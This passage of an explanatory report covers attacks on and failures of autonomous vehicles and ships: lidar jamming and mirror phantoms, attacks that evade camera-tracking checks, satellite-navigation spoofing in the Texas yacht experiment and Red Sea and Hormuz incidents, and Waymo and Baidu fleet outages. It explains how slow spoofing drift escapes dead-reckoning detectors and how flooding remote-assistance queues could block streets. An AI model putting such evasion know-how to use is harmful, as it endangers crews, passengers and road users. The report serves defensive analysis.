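Another approach is to recover the real echoes after the attack. Most lidars pick out the strongest peak in the incoming light and discard the full record. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, kept that record and compared receivers that measure at the same instant. An attacker's beam is wider than the lidar, so all the receivers register the same false pulses, but their real echoes differ because each laser hits something different. A neural network trained on simulated attacks learned to remove the shared pulses. On a production-ready sensor under real attack, it restored 92% of the hidden vehicles in stationary scenes and 73% in driving scenes at up to 30.5 km/h.

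That is a large improvement on a lidar that detects almost nothing, but the defended lidar still misses about one vehicle in four while driving. The team had no attack-free recordings of the driving scenes, so some of those vehicles might have gone undetected even without an attack. The real-world test again used a known attack. The defence should work as long as attackers cannot send different pulses to neighbouring receivers, which Yoshida and colleagues consider impossible from outside the lidar.

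None of these methods stops a mirror, because a reflected pulse is the lidar's own and carries the right fingerprint.

### Consistency checks

A consistency check looks for reports that could not all be true. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to mirrors. The program first finds large flat surfaces that might be mirrors, then looks for points that appear to lie behind them. The lidar cannot have measured such points directly, because a mirror is opaque. They should also look dim because the light has bounced off the mirror twice, so a mirror that reflects 90% of the light returns only 81% of what a direct view would. If the evidence persists over several scans, the program deletes the points.

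The program removed 96.31% of the phantom's points in recordings from the experiments by Yahia and colleagues, and kept 99.99% of the other points. The team tested its effect on driving only in simulation, where a car without the program stopped for the phantom and was rear-ended. With the program running, the car did not stop and there was no collision. The researchers also analysed an attacker who knows every setting and could look for a mirror outside the conditions the method covers, which include a board that is large enough and brighter than its surroundings. The method does not address curved or moving mirrors, or mirrors that hide objects.

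Checks on camera tracking have done worse against informed attackers. PercepGuard examines how the tracking box moves and changes shape, and raises an alarm if it does not behave like a pedestrian's. It caught 60.7% of the original umbrella attacks. Xie and colleagues then redesigned the pattern so that the false box would move plausibly. The detection rate fell to 2.8%, and the attack remained nearly as effective. A second check, VOGUES, also looks at body pose. Its detection rate fell from 88.8% to 52.4%, and the remaining alarms are less useful than that rate suggests, because an ordinary umbrella set it off 66.3% of the time.

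These figures matter for the quick security checks that the White House asked for in 2020. A regulator could run a fixed set of known attacks on each new software version in an afternoon, and PercepGuard would score 60.7% every time. To find the 2.8% figure, researchers had to study the defence and design an attack around it. Many defences have not been tested this way. *AD²* (2026), which describes a detector for attacks on driving cameras, acknowledges that its simulated attackers did not know about the detector.

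A vehicle that detects an attack must still choose a response. Flooding produces a distinctive random pattern that software should be able to recognise, and Sato and colleagues suggest that the vehicle then slow down. Slowing down is sensible if a pedestrian may be hidden ahead, but it also helps an attacker who only wants to block the street.

### Combining sensors

Sensor fusion can help because an attacker who fools the lidar still has to deal with the cameras and radar, but how much it helps depends on what the software does when the sensors disagree. Suppose an attacker can fool the lidar 90% of the time and the camera 10% of the time, independently. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, the attacker can hide a real obstacle only 9% of the time but can create a phantom one 91% of the time. If the car brakes only when both agree, the two figures swap. Real fusion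 software weighs its sensors in subtler ways, but it still has to trade missed obstacles against needless stops. Designers who put pedestrians first will accept more phantoms. Bouferroum and colleagues note that a phantom created with a mirror can stop a car even when the software labels it only as "unknown".

Extra lidars add less protection than one might expect. Lidars that scan the same area interfere with each other, so probably only one covers each part of the scene.

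Attackers who know about sensor fusion have already defeated it in research systems. Khan and colleagues describe objects designed to disrupt camera, lidar and radar at once, and false lidar points placed to match the camera image. The second attack works because a single camera measures direction well but distance poorly. If the false points lie in the same direction as a real car, the camera appears to confirm them at the wrong distance. Khan and colleagues also combined false lidar points with an infrared laser aimed at the camera, but only in simulation. They found that few of the 48 studies had examined fusion.

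None of these experiments tested the fusion software in commercial robotaxis. Before publishing, Sato and colleagues warned companies that use lidar in highly automated cars. They acknowledged that operators such as Waymo may have their own countermeasures, but outsiders cannot check how well those work.

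## False satellite navigation signals at sea and in the air

A false satellite navigation signal can mislead every receiver in range, whereas a roadside laser misleads one car at a time. Ships and aircraft now encounter such signals regularly, especially near war zones. The ships in the accidents described below all had crews, who could compare their instruments with the view from the bridge. On a drone or a crewless ship, software or remote operators have to make that comparison.

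### How a receiver calculates its position

A navigation satellite broadcasts its position and the time. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get a distance. Engineers call the result a pseudorange, because the receiver's cheap clock makes it wrong:

ρ = r + cb + ε

Here ρ is the measured range, r is the true distance, c is the speed of light, b is the clock error and ε is noise. A clock error of a millionth of a second adds 300 metres to every measured range. Because this error is the same for every satellite, the receiver can treat it as a fourth unknown, alongside the three coordinates of its position, and solve for all four using four satellites.

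This calculation does not depend on who sent the signals. Bhatti and Humphreys, in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, explain that military GPS signals are unpredictable by design, while civil signals are unencrypted, unauthenticated and have a structure specified in public documents. The data that civil signals carry is also easy to predict. An attacker can produce matching signals and transmit them with more power than the real ones, which are faint. If the forged arrival times are consistent with each other, the receiver solves its equations as usual and reports a false position.

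The receiver's correction for its own clock error helps the attacker. If one transmitter sends forged versions of all the satellites' signals, the distance from the transmitter to a ship delays them all equally, and the ship's receiver treats that delay as part of its clock error. Every receiver in range therefore calculates the same false position, wherever it is.

Jamming is easier to notice than spoofing because a jammed receiver loses its position and can raise an alarm, while a spoofed one appears to work normally. News reports often call both "GPS jamming".

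False satellite navigation signals are hardest to notice when they shift the displayed position slowly. Suppose the false position drifts sideways at 0.5 metres per second, or about one knot. The autopilot or helmsman steers the other way to keep the displayed position on the planned line, just as they would in an ordinary current. After 30 minutes (1,800 seconds), the ship is 900 metres off track, but the display still shows it on course.

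### The Texas experiments

In June 2012, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin used a forged satellite navigation signal to take control of an $80,000 drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The signal made the drone's receiver report that the drone was rising straight up, so the drone descended to compensate. The researchers' Scientific American article, *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace*, gives their distance from the drone as about half a kilometre, while *Drone Hack*, by Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, gives it as half a mile.

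UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* describes the team's test as the first unequivocal demonstration that spoofing could commandeer a drone. Iran had claimed to have brought down an American military drone this way in 2011, but nobody had proved it. Many drones carry a barometer, which can contradict a false climb if the software gives it enough weight, but there is no equally cheap check on a false sideways movement.

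A year later, Bhatti and Humphreys accepted an invitation to try the method aboard the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean. They received genuine signals through an antenna on the aft deck and transmitted false ones towards the yacht's GPS antennas above the bridge. The captain and crew steered to keep the displayed position within 200 metres of a planned line.

The researchers first made the false position drift sideways at 0.5 metres per second. They increased the drift to 2 metres per second when the error reached 200 metres and stopped it at 700 metres, leaving the yacht on a track parallel to the one it appeared to be following. Because the equipment was on board, the experiment did not show how hard the attack would be from another vessel.

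Bhatti and Humphreys then tested a detector on the recorded data. It used dead reckoning to estimate the yacht's position from its heading and speed, and compared that estimate with GPS every 250 seconds. The yacht's speed log was broken, so they assumed a constant 15 knots. The detector missed the slow drift, which covers 200 metres in only 400 seconds, enough time for one or two checks. It caught the faster drift before the error reached 700 metres in four of five trials, which differed only in the timing of the checks.

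Dead reckoning can protect a ship from false satellite signals in mid-ocean, but not in a narrow channel. In calculations that allowed a detector based on dead reckoning about one false alarm a month, the worst-case attack had a better than 90% chance of pushing a ship 400 metres off track undetected. If the ship could safely stray 7 kilometres, the detector almost always caught the attack in time. Checking more often would not have helped, because less error would build up between checks, and ordinary currents would set off a more sensitive detector.

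### The grounding of *MSC Antonia*

*MSC Antonia*, a 304-metre container ship sailing from Sudan, ran aground near Jeddah on 10 May 2025. Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) reports that the tracking company Pole Star Global concluded from the ship's AIS broadcasts that fake signals had given the crew an inaccurate position. Another tracking company, Windward, had already judged interference the likely cause. The day before the grounding, UK Maritime Trade Operations (UKMTO), which passes warnings to merchant ships, said that several vessels in the Red Sea had reported interference lasting hours.

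*She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock et al., September 2026) provides stronger evidence of spoofing. It reports that ships near Port Sudan had already appeared on false straight tracks in January 2025, four to five months before the grounding. Those tracks matched the latitude of *MSC Antonia*'s false track to five decimal places of a degree, or about one metre. On 21 January, for example, the reported position of the bulk carrier *Charmous* jumped onto such a line, and at least 11 other ships within 50 kilometres showed the same displacement at overlapping times. Unrelated ships do not develop identical faults, so an outside transmitter almost certainly produced these tracks, and *MSC Antonia*'s receiver very probably picked up the same kind of signal.

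It is less clear how the false signal led to the grounding. AIS records the position a ship's receiver calculated, but not what the crew saw or did. The false tracks began with an abrupt jump and ran for tens of kilometres, which an alert crew should notice much sooner than the yacht's slow drift. Pole Star's analyst called the interference unsophisticated. The crew may have followed the false position, or recognised it as false and then misjudged where they were without GPS. A better spoofing alarm would have helped in the first case, and a better backup for GPS in the second.

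Raymaker and colleagues nevertheless blame the spoofing for the grounding. The ship's operator had not publicly confirmed that explanation, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. Shipping Telegraph's *MSC Antonia still stranded after running aground off Jeddah* reports that a claims specialist put the ship about 20 nautical miles northwest of Jeddah but gave no cause. Liberia, where the ship is registered, does not appear to have published an investigation. The ship stayed aground for more than five weeks.

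### The collision of *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn*

Just after midnight on 17 June 2025, the tanker *Front Eagle* turned sharply right and collided with another tanker, *Adalynn*, near the Strait of Hormuz. *Front Eagle* was carrying about 2 million barrels of crude oil, according to Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding*. Both ships caught fire, and the United Arab Emirates coast guard rescued *Adalynn*'s 24 crew members.

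Iran and Israel were exchanging missiles at the time, and Lloyd's List reported that UKMTO had warned of increased interference the day before. Windward's *GPS Jamming Falsely Placed VLCC Front Eagle in Iran Prior to Collision* reported that *Front Eagle* had experienced sustained interference on its way through the strait, and that interference had affected about 1,000 vessels in the region between 12 and 15 June. This shows that false positions were common in the area, but not that either crew relied on one when the ships collided.

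Officials and the ship's operator gave a different account. MarineLink's *UAE Cites "Navigational Error" as Crash Cause Near Strait of Hormuz* (2025) reports that the UAE's energy ministry, citing preliminary information, said one of the vessels had probably made a navigational misjudgement and drew no link to interference. *Front Eagle*'s operator, Frontline, called it a navigational incident unrelated to the conflict, and UKMTO said there was no indication of hostile activity. These statements do not rule out interference, since a misleading display can cause a misjudgement, but no public finding establishes that this happened.

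An AIS video showed the two ships turning towards each other shortly before the collision, but interference was corrupting AIS positions in the area, so the video is weak evidence. The ships' own recordings of radar images and bridge conversations would be better evidence for investigators.

Interference is also a less natural explanation for a collision than for a grounding. Crews avoid other ships mainly by radar and by looking out of the window, and Bhatti and Humphreys point out that neither needs satellite navigation. Radar cannot detect a shoal, so a crew must know its own position to avoid one. The case for blaming spoofing is therefore considerably weaker for the *Front Eagle* collision than for the *MSC Antonia* grounding.

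### How much interference there is

Raymaker and colleagues made the first global measurement of spoofing at sea, using AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. Their software flagged a ship's report as impossible if it showed a speed above 60 knots, a position on land, or a jump of more than 5 kilometres from where the ship should have been. They counted an episode when at least 70% of a ship's reports over half an hour were impossible. They then looked for places where many unrelated ships had episodes at the same time, because a faulty transponder or a captain hiding a ship's position usually affects only one ship.

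The team found 31 persistent zones, 22 with strong evidence of spoofing. Outside reports supported 13 of the 22, including zones in the Black Sea, the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz. Dozens of ships off Israel appeared to be at the same airport in Jordan, as expected if a single transmitter were sending every receiver the same false position. The team suspects that air defences were trying to mislead drones and affected ships by accident.

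One of the previously unreported zones was in the Gulf of Mexico, where the reported positions of almost 200 vessels jumped in sync on 31 December 2024. The team also found these jumps in public US government data. They suggest that American testing or anti-drug operations might be the cause, but have no direct evidence.

At least one episode affected 2,663 vessels, or about 0.7% of those in the study. Raymaker and colleagues call their measurements a lower bound because the method misses small displacements and attacks on single ships. It would have missed the yacht experiment, which involved one vessel and a small displacement. A drift of 0.5 metres per second would take almost three hours to reach the method's 5-kilometre threshold.

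AIS studies can also produce false alarms. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026) found recurrent patterns in several regions, including the Baltic, but also flagged events around Amsterdam, Stockholm and Fort Lauderdale that may have been data errors. Raymaker and colleagues checked for false alarms by running their method on 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing. In the median port, it flagged less than 0.1% of vessels.

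Interference increased sharply during the Iran war in 2026. On 10 March, the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026), which issues security advice to merchant ships, counted more than 600 disruptions to satellite navigation in 24 hours around the Strait of Hormuz. These affected several hundred ships and other maritime assets. *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens*, published by Inside GNSS, gives an estimate of about 1,100 affected ships since the start of the air campaign. A JMIC (2026) advisory covering the period to 21 May still reported periodic interference near Cyprus and the Levant.

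*The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (Radionavigation Lab, 2026) explains that affected ships can also confuse their neighbours, because they rebroadcast their false positions over AIS and other ships then display them. An experienced crew on a single ship might get through the strait by eye, but more than 100 vessels with unreliable positions make this much harder.

The figures for aircraft come from reports that airlines submit to the International Air Transport Association (IATA). Between 2023 and 2025, reports of jamming rose by 67% and reports of spoofing by 193%, according to Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation* (2026). Growth in air traffic explains little of this, since IATA (2026) counted 38.7 million flights in 2025, only 2% more than the year before. Better reporting may account for some of the increase, so spoofing incidents may have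 grown less than the reports of them.

### Defences against false positions

Using more satellite systems offers limited protection. In May 2025, ships near the Strait of Hormuz reported trouble with equipment that used the American, European and Russian systems together, according to the insurer Steamship Mutual. The affected equipment included electronic charts, radar plotting aids, AIS and distress radios, all of which take their position from the same receivers.

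Signal authentication adds a code to the satellite's data to prove where it came from, much like the codes that protect messages inside a car. Europe's Galileo system offers this to civil users, and publishes the key for each code shortly after the code itself. Receivers can then check messages they already have, while forgers don't get the key in time to create a valid code. An attacker can still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them late, with valid codes. Authentication also doesn't prevent jamming, and a receiver that correctly rejects a forged signal may be left without a position.

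Directional antennas can help detect forgeries because genuine signals arrive from satellites all over the sky, while forged ones usually come from one transmitter. Suppose a ship has two antennas a metre apart. A signal arriving at an angle θ to the line between them travels cos θ metres farther to one antenna than to the other, which is 87 centimetres at 30 degrees and 17 centimetres at 80 degrees. This extra distance varies with the direction of each real satellite, but is the same for all forgeries sent from one place. Bhatti and Humphreys considered this method especially promising for ships, where the extra size and cost matter less than on a small drone. Larger groups of antennas can also suppress signals from the direction of a jammer.

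Inertial sensors can replace satellite navigation only briefly, because their errors grow quickly. If an accelerometer has a constant bias a, the position error after t seconds is ½at². For a bias of one thousandth of gravity, or 0.0098 metres per second squared, the error is about 18 metres after a minute and more than 1.5 kilometres after ten. Such a sensor can expose a sudden jump of several kilometres, but it protects poorly against a slow drift at speed v, because its own error exceeds the false drift after 2v/a seconds. At 0.5 metres per second, that takes 102 seconds, by which time the false position has moved only 51 metres. A sensor with a tenth of the bias would extend this time to 17 minutes, but would cost more.

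Radar and visual fixes do not accumulate error in this way. In March 2026 JMIC advised crews to compare GPS with radar ranges and visual bearings, and to put more people on the bridge in narrow waters. Bhatti and Humphreys agree that proper use of radar would improve security, but they note that it cannot detect the coast beyond about 20 kilometres. Even when all the equipment is working, tides and imprecise charts can make the radar image of the shoreline a poor match for the chart. Many crews therefore do not attempt the comparison, or would not trust the result if it disagreed with GPS.

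Ground transmitters could provide a radio position independent of satellites. The best-known proposal is eLoran, an upgrade of the older Loran-C system. Its low-frequency signals arrive much stronger than satellite signals, so jamming them takes far more power. But the US Coast Guard abandoned Loran-C in 2010, and a ship can use eLoran only within range of working stations. The British government is urging the International Maritime Organization to approve eLoran as an input to commercial ships' navigation systems, according to *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) by RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS.

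Federal agencies have paid for some of the research on these alternatives. Bhatti and Humphreys tested whether the instruments that ships already carry could expose a false position, with support from the National Science Foundation and a university centre funded by the Department of Transportation. They doubted that any detector using common ship sensors could reliably catch a subtle attack in time. Detecting spoofing was still a priority on the White House's technology list in August 2026.

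Bhatti and Humphreys suggest that maritime authorities use their method to calculate the risk of an undetected error for a given approach, much as aviation authorities already do for faults in satellite navigation. A regulator could then require a backup wherever the safe channel is narrower than the error an attacker could cause undetected. This would be quicker than testing every ship against every possible forged signal, but it depends on realistic assumptions about currents and attackers.

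### Ships and drones without a crew

Crews can detect false AIS data by checking it against radar and what they can see. INTERTANKO, an association of tanker owners, describes a fake AIS target that moved like a real ship and was apparently meant to force a tanker into Iranian waters. The crew found no radar echo and saw nothing through binoculars. BIMCO, another shipping association, warns that attackers place such targets near a ship's course to make it turn, and advises crews to put visual and radar observations first. A crewless ship with radar and cameras could make the same comparison if its designers gave those sensors priority over AIS.

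People are not always good at checking GPS against what they see around them. In June 1995 the antenna cable of the cruise liner *Royal Majesty* came loose, and its GPS unit switched to dead reckoning without the crew noticing. The ship drifted 31 kilometres off course on its way to Boston. The crew misidentified one buoy, ignored the absence of another and kept relying on the display even after a lookout saw blue and white water ahead. Minutes later the ship ran aground near Nantucket. Years of reliable GPS can make a crew complacent, but they would not affect software that compared every buoy with the chart. Such software might well have prevented the accident.

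Software makes only the comparisons it was designed to make. The *Royal Majesty*'s lookout noticed discoloured water without needing a rule about it, but a program would have to recognise that such water is dangerous. An alarm threshold high enough to ignore ordinary errors in charts and currents would also miss a slow drift in position.

People ashore can replace only part of what a crew provides. If their screen shows the position the ship calculated from false signals, the ship will appear to be on course, as it did to the yacht's crew. To spot the error, they need the ship's raw radar and camera images. Sending these requires a much faster data link than sending a position report, and an attacker may jam that link too.

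A crew that stops trusting GPS can slow down and steer by radar and eye. A crewless ship may try to stop safely instead, but if it uses the false signal to hold position, it will drift as the false position shifts, while appearing to stay still. A hovering drone has the same problem. If a vehicle ignores GPS and has only a low-cost inertial sensor, its position estimate soon becomes unreliable. With 200 metres of clear water on either side and a sensor bias of 1 milli-g, the sensor's error alone could put a ship aground in just over three minutes.

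## Robotaxis stopped by power cuts, road closures and system outages

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's robotaxis stopped at darkened junctions across the affected area. Nobody had attacked the cars, and Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that their software did not seem to have failed either. He called the incident an "operational management failure", because too many cars needed help at once. An attacker could aim for the same result to block a city.

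### From dark signals to a suspended service

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes it also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it should proceed, and waits for the answer. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo said it introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment.

Waymo (2026) later described the day to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services. Signals began to go dark around noon, and for several hours the cars crossed the junctions without notable trouble. At about 3 pm Waymo started recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power. Around 5 pm the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stayed at junctions until somebody answered. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and told its cars to park or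 return to the depot. It resumed the service the next day, except where the power was still out. Koopman thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having problems.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops, about two per car, that lasted two minutes or more and counted as needing outside help under the commission's definition. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, although only 829 cars were in the area. After more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

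Waymo points out that the count of long stops includes those caused by ordinary congestion, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had occurred at a dark signal, the cars would have made more than four crossings for each long stop. A bigger gap in the data is that the count doesn't record how long each stop lasted, so a two-minute stop and a one-hour stop each count once. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

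Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the requests they send.

### Why the queue grew so quickly

A simple model with invented numbers shows why a team that is large enough on most days can fail in a blackout. Suppose 10 assistants support 800 cars and spend an average of half a minute on each request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day, each car needs help once every two hours, at times unrelated to the other cars' requests, which produces about seven requests a minute. The standard formula for such queues, which assumes random arrivals and varying call lengths, predicts that about one request in 400 will have to wait.

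In a blackout the requests share a cause. Suppose each car now asks for help after every 10 minutes of driving. If all 800 kept moving, they would send 80 requests a minute, four times what the assistants can handle. A queue forms, and it levels off only because a waiting car does not ask again. If N cars share a team that answers μ requests a minute, each car gets an answer once every N/μ minutes. If it drives for T of those minutes, it spends the rest waiting:

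W = N/μ − T

With N = 800, μ = 20 and T = 10, the wait is 30 minutes, and three-quarters of the fleet is stationary at any moment.

Doubling the staff would cut the wait to 10 minutes, but half the cars would still be stopped. Eliminating the queue would take more than 40 assistants, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. If the cars could drive for an hour between requests, they would send about 13 a minute, and the original 10 assistants could handle them. Waymo's regional blackout setting works this way.

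Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, told supervisors in March 2026 that the company could also add remote staff as demand rose, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Extra staff would have to start very quickly, because in the example about 380 cars are already waiting after 10 minutes. KQED reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, but it is unclear whether 70 was the whole workforce or the number on duty.

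The formula also leaves out traffic. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may therefore have to free cars in a particular order, which is difficult if their tools handle each car separately.

### Ambulances, fire engines and the hotline

Waymo's telephone hotline for police, firefighters and ambulance crews was also overloaded. San Francisco's emergency management director, Mary Ellen Carroll, said her staff called it 31 times during the outage, according to The Voice of San Francisco. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

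According to SFCTA's account of the March hearing, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. In January, Waymo had told the state commission that its cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. The two accounts are compatible, but even one blocked ambulance can lead to a death.

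Before the blackout, officials said in the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) that the fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference by driverless cars that year. Patrick Rabbitt, the department's deputy chief of operations, told the 2026 hearing that firefighters cannot always reach Waymo by phone, and that remote staff sometimes cannot move the car. Firefighters or police then have to move it themselves, as they did twice during the blackout. Moving a car with no steering wheel, a design that needs federal permission, would be harder.

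Since July 2026, a California law, AB 1777, has required robotaxi companies to connect first responders to a human operator within 30 seconds. A company that normally meets that limit could still miss it in an earthquake, when many people call at once. Even if responders reach an operator, the car may not move.

The city's fire and emergency departments wanted to send their "avoid the area" notices directly to Waymo's software, but Waymo would not commit to this at the hearing. One such notice could keep hundreds of cars away from a fire without a phone call. A forged notice could keep robotaxis out of a whole district, which might tempt attackers, so Waymo would need to check where each notice came from.

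### Remote assistants as a safeguard and a way in

The San Francisco power cut highlighted a need to regulate remote assistance, according to Carrier Management (2025). It makes the cars safer only when someone is free to answer and the connection works. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks. Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog of requests, so it is unclear how much lost connections contributed.

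Some of the assistants work in the Philippines. Bilal Mahmood, a San Francisco supervisor, asked how Waymo could justify relying on people there to assess an emergency in his city. Jain replied that their location "had no implications" for the outage. Jain is probably right about the queue, because the wait depends on the number of assistants and their speed. Staff overseas also keep their electricity during a power cut in San Francisco, whereas Waymo's local facilities lost theirs.

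Basing remote assistants overseas creates other risks. Their connection to the cars is longer and can fail in more places. An assistant may not recognise an unusual local junction, and an American regulator would find it harder to inspect the office or check how the company vets its staff. Better training and a second centre in another region would reduce some of these risks. If every job moved to one office in California, the same disaster could disable both the cars and the people helping them.

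One way to attack remote assistance is to take over a remote assistant's account, much as researchers took over the accounts of connected-car owners. Operators can restrict the commands that cars accept from such an account, limit how many cars it can instruct, and require a second person to approve orders to the whole fleet.

An attacker could also block streets without breaking into any system, by finding an easy way to make many cars request help and fill the queue. Passwords and encryption would not prevent this, because every request would be genuine. The defences are the same as for a blackout: cars that need less help, an early alarm, and a rule for suspending service before stopped cars fill the streets.

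### A fleet failure in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, owned by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Caixin Global (2026) reported that a suspected system failure had triggered safety stops starting at 8:57 pm. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). The police reported no injuries, but videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the stopped cars (Wang, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, 2026).

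A passenger surnamed Lu said he spent nearly two hours in a car stopped in the middle of a ring road while large trucks passed on both sides. His video showed the car's help line repeatedly hanging up on him, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. GDN Online reported that the doors could open, but heavy traffic made some passengers reluctant to get out.

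In San Francisco the cause was outside the fleet, and most cars got moving again once somebody answered them. Police in Wuhan blamed the system itself, though they had not established the cause when they made their first statements. The Wuhan outage may have been a common-cause failure in which every car did what its designers intended. Stopping is a reasonable response to a fault in one car on a quiet street, but it is much more dangerous on a fast ring road. When a hundred cars stop together, they also overwhelm the people meant to rescue them.

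Chinese regulators responded by suspending new licences for autonomous vehicles across the industry, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. The suspension also delays companies whose systems may not share the fault, but a regulator that cannot quickly tell which fleets are vulnerable has few more targeted options.

### Closed freeway lanes

In May 2026, some Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones when they should have stopped or turned away. Waymo halted freeway rides and in June recalled thousands of cars after some had passed signs marking closed ramps, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

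Despite the corrections, Waymo's cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 9 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder as it tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

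The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a DMV spokesperson cited "recurring incursions" into zones where construction workers were present. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars kept running on city streets.

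Waymo announced two recalls on 20 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Each covers 4,488 cars, apparently the entire fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a fault Waymo fixed with a software update before it filed the recall. Hand signals also pose a security problem, because a car that obeys a police officer's gestures might obey an impostor's.

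Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane incidents, but so few incidents are only weak evidence that entering closed lanes is safe. If each incident carried a 24% chance of a collision, and the incidents were independent, there would still be about a 5% chance of no collisions in all 11. The evidence is weaker still because three of the cars entered the same closure, so their incidents were not independent.

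Fixing the blackout failures can make the freeway failures worse, and vice versa. After the blackout, Waymo updated its software so that cars would cross dark junctions "more decisively" and ask for help less often. A car that is too decisive may drive past cones that should have made it stop. Waymo can reduce one error without increasing the other by giving the cars better information, such as a reliable list of closed lanes, but not by adjusting their caution alone.

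The freeway case also shows the value of being able to change a whole fleet at once. Waymo could remotely remove freeways from its cars' operating domain, and the DMV could restrict one kind of road while leaving the rest of the service running. But the state had no way to find out before October that the corrections made after May were inadequate. A standard set of closed-lane tests, repeated after each update, would be a modest version of the quick validation that the White House requested in 2020.

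### Crash rates and what they leave out

Waymo, the company whose cars had these failures, has a very good crash record. It compared its cars with human drivers across 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for people driving in the same places. That difference amounts to about 841 crashes avoided. Crashes causing serious injury or death were 95% less frequent. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

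Waymo took its own crash data from the reports that federal regulators require. For human drivers, it used police records and mileage estimates from the counties where it operates. It excluded freeways and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since busy streets have more crashes. It also raised the human rate for injury crashes to account for the 32% that people never report to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would fall only to about 74%.

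Researchers at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They read descriptions of crashes reported up to the end of 2024 and judged which would have led a reasonable person to call the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but the sample was small.

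The analysis was independent but relied on Waymo's mileage figures and the companies' own crash reports. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly half the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. They caution that a lower crash rate than human drivers have does not alone make a service safe, partly because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. They also want federal crash reports to distinguish remote assistance from remote driving, which the reports do not currently do.

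Both studies give strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often on ordinary streets, but neither measures the failures in San Francisco or on the freeways. The ambulance that waited 40 minutes was not in a crash. The closed-lane incidents caused no collisions and happened on roads that both studies exclude. Waymo counts a crash if another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars, but not if a driver swerves around the car and hits somebody else, because police records would not list the Waymo as a crashed vehicle either.

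Waymo's confidence intervals also treat crashes as independent, so they do not cover common-cause failures. If an earthquake left thousands of cars stopped in front of fire engines, the blockage could do more harm in one night than the cars' good driving prevents in months, or it could do very little. Too few such events have occurred to tell. The more than 800 avoided injury crashes still matter, but they are not evidence that the fleet is ready for a disaster.

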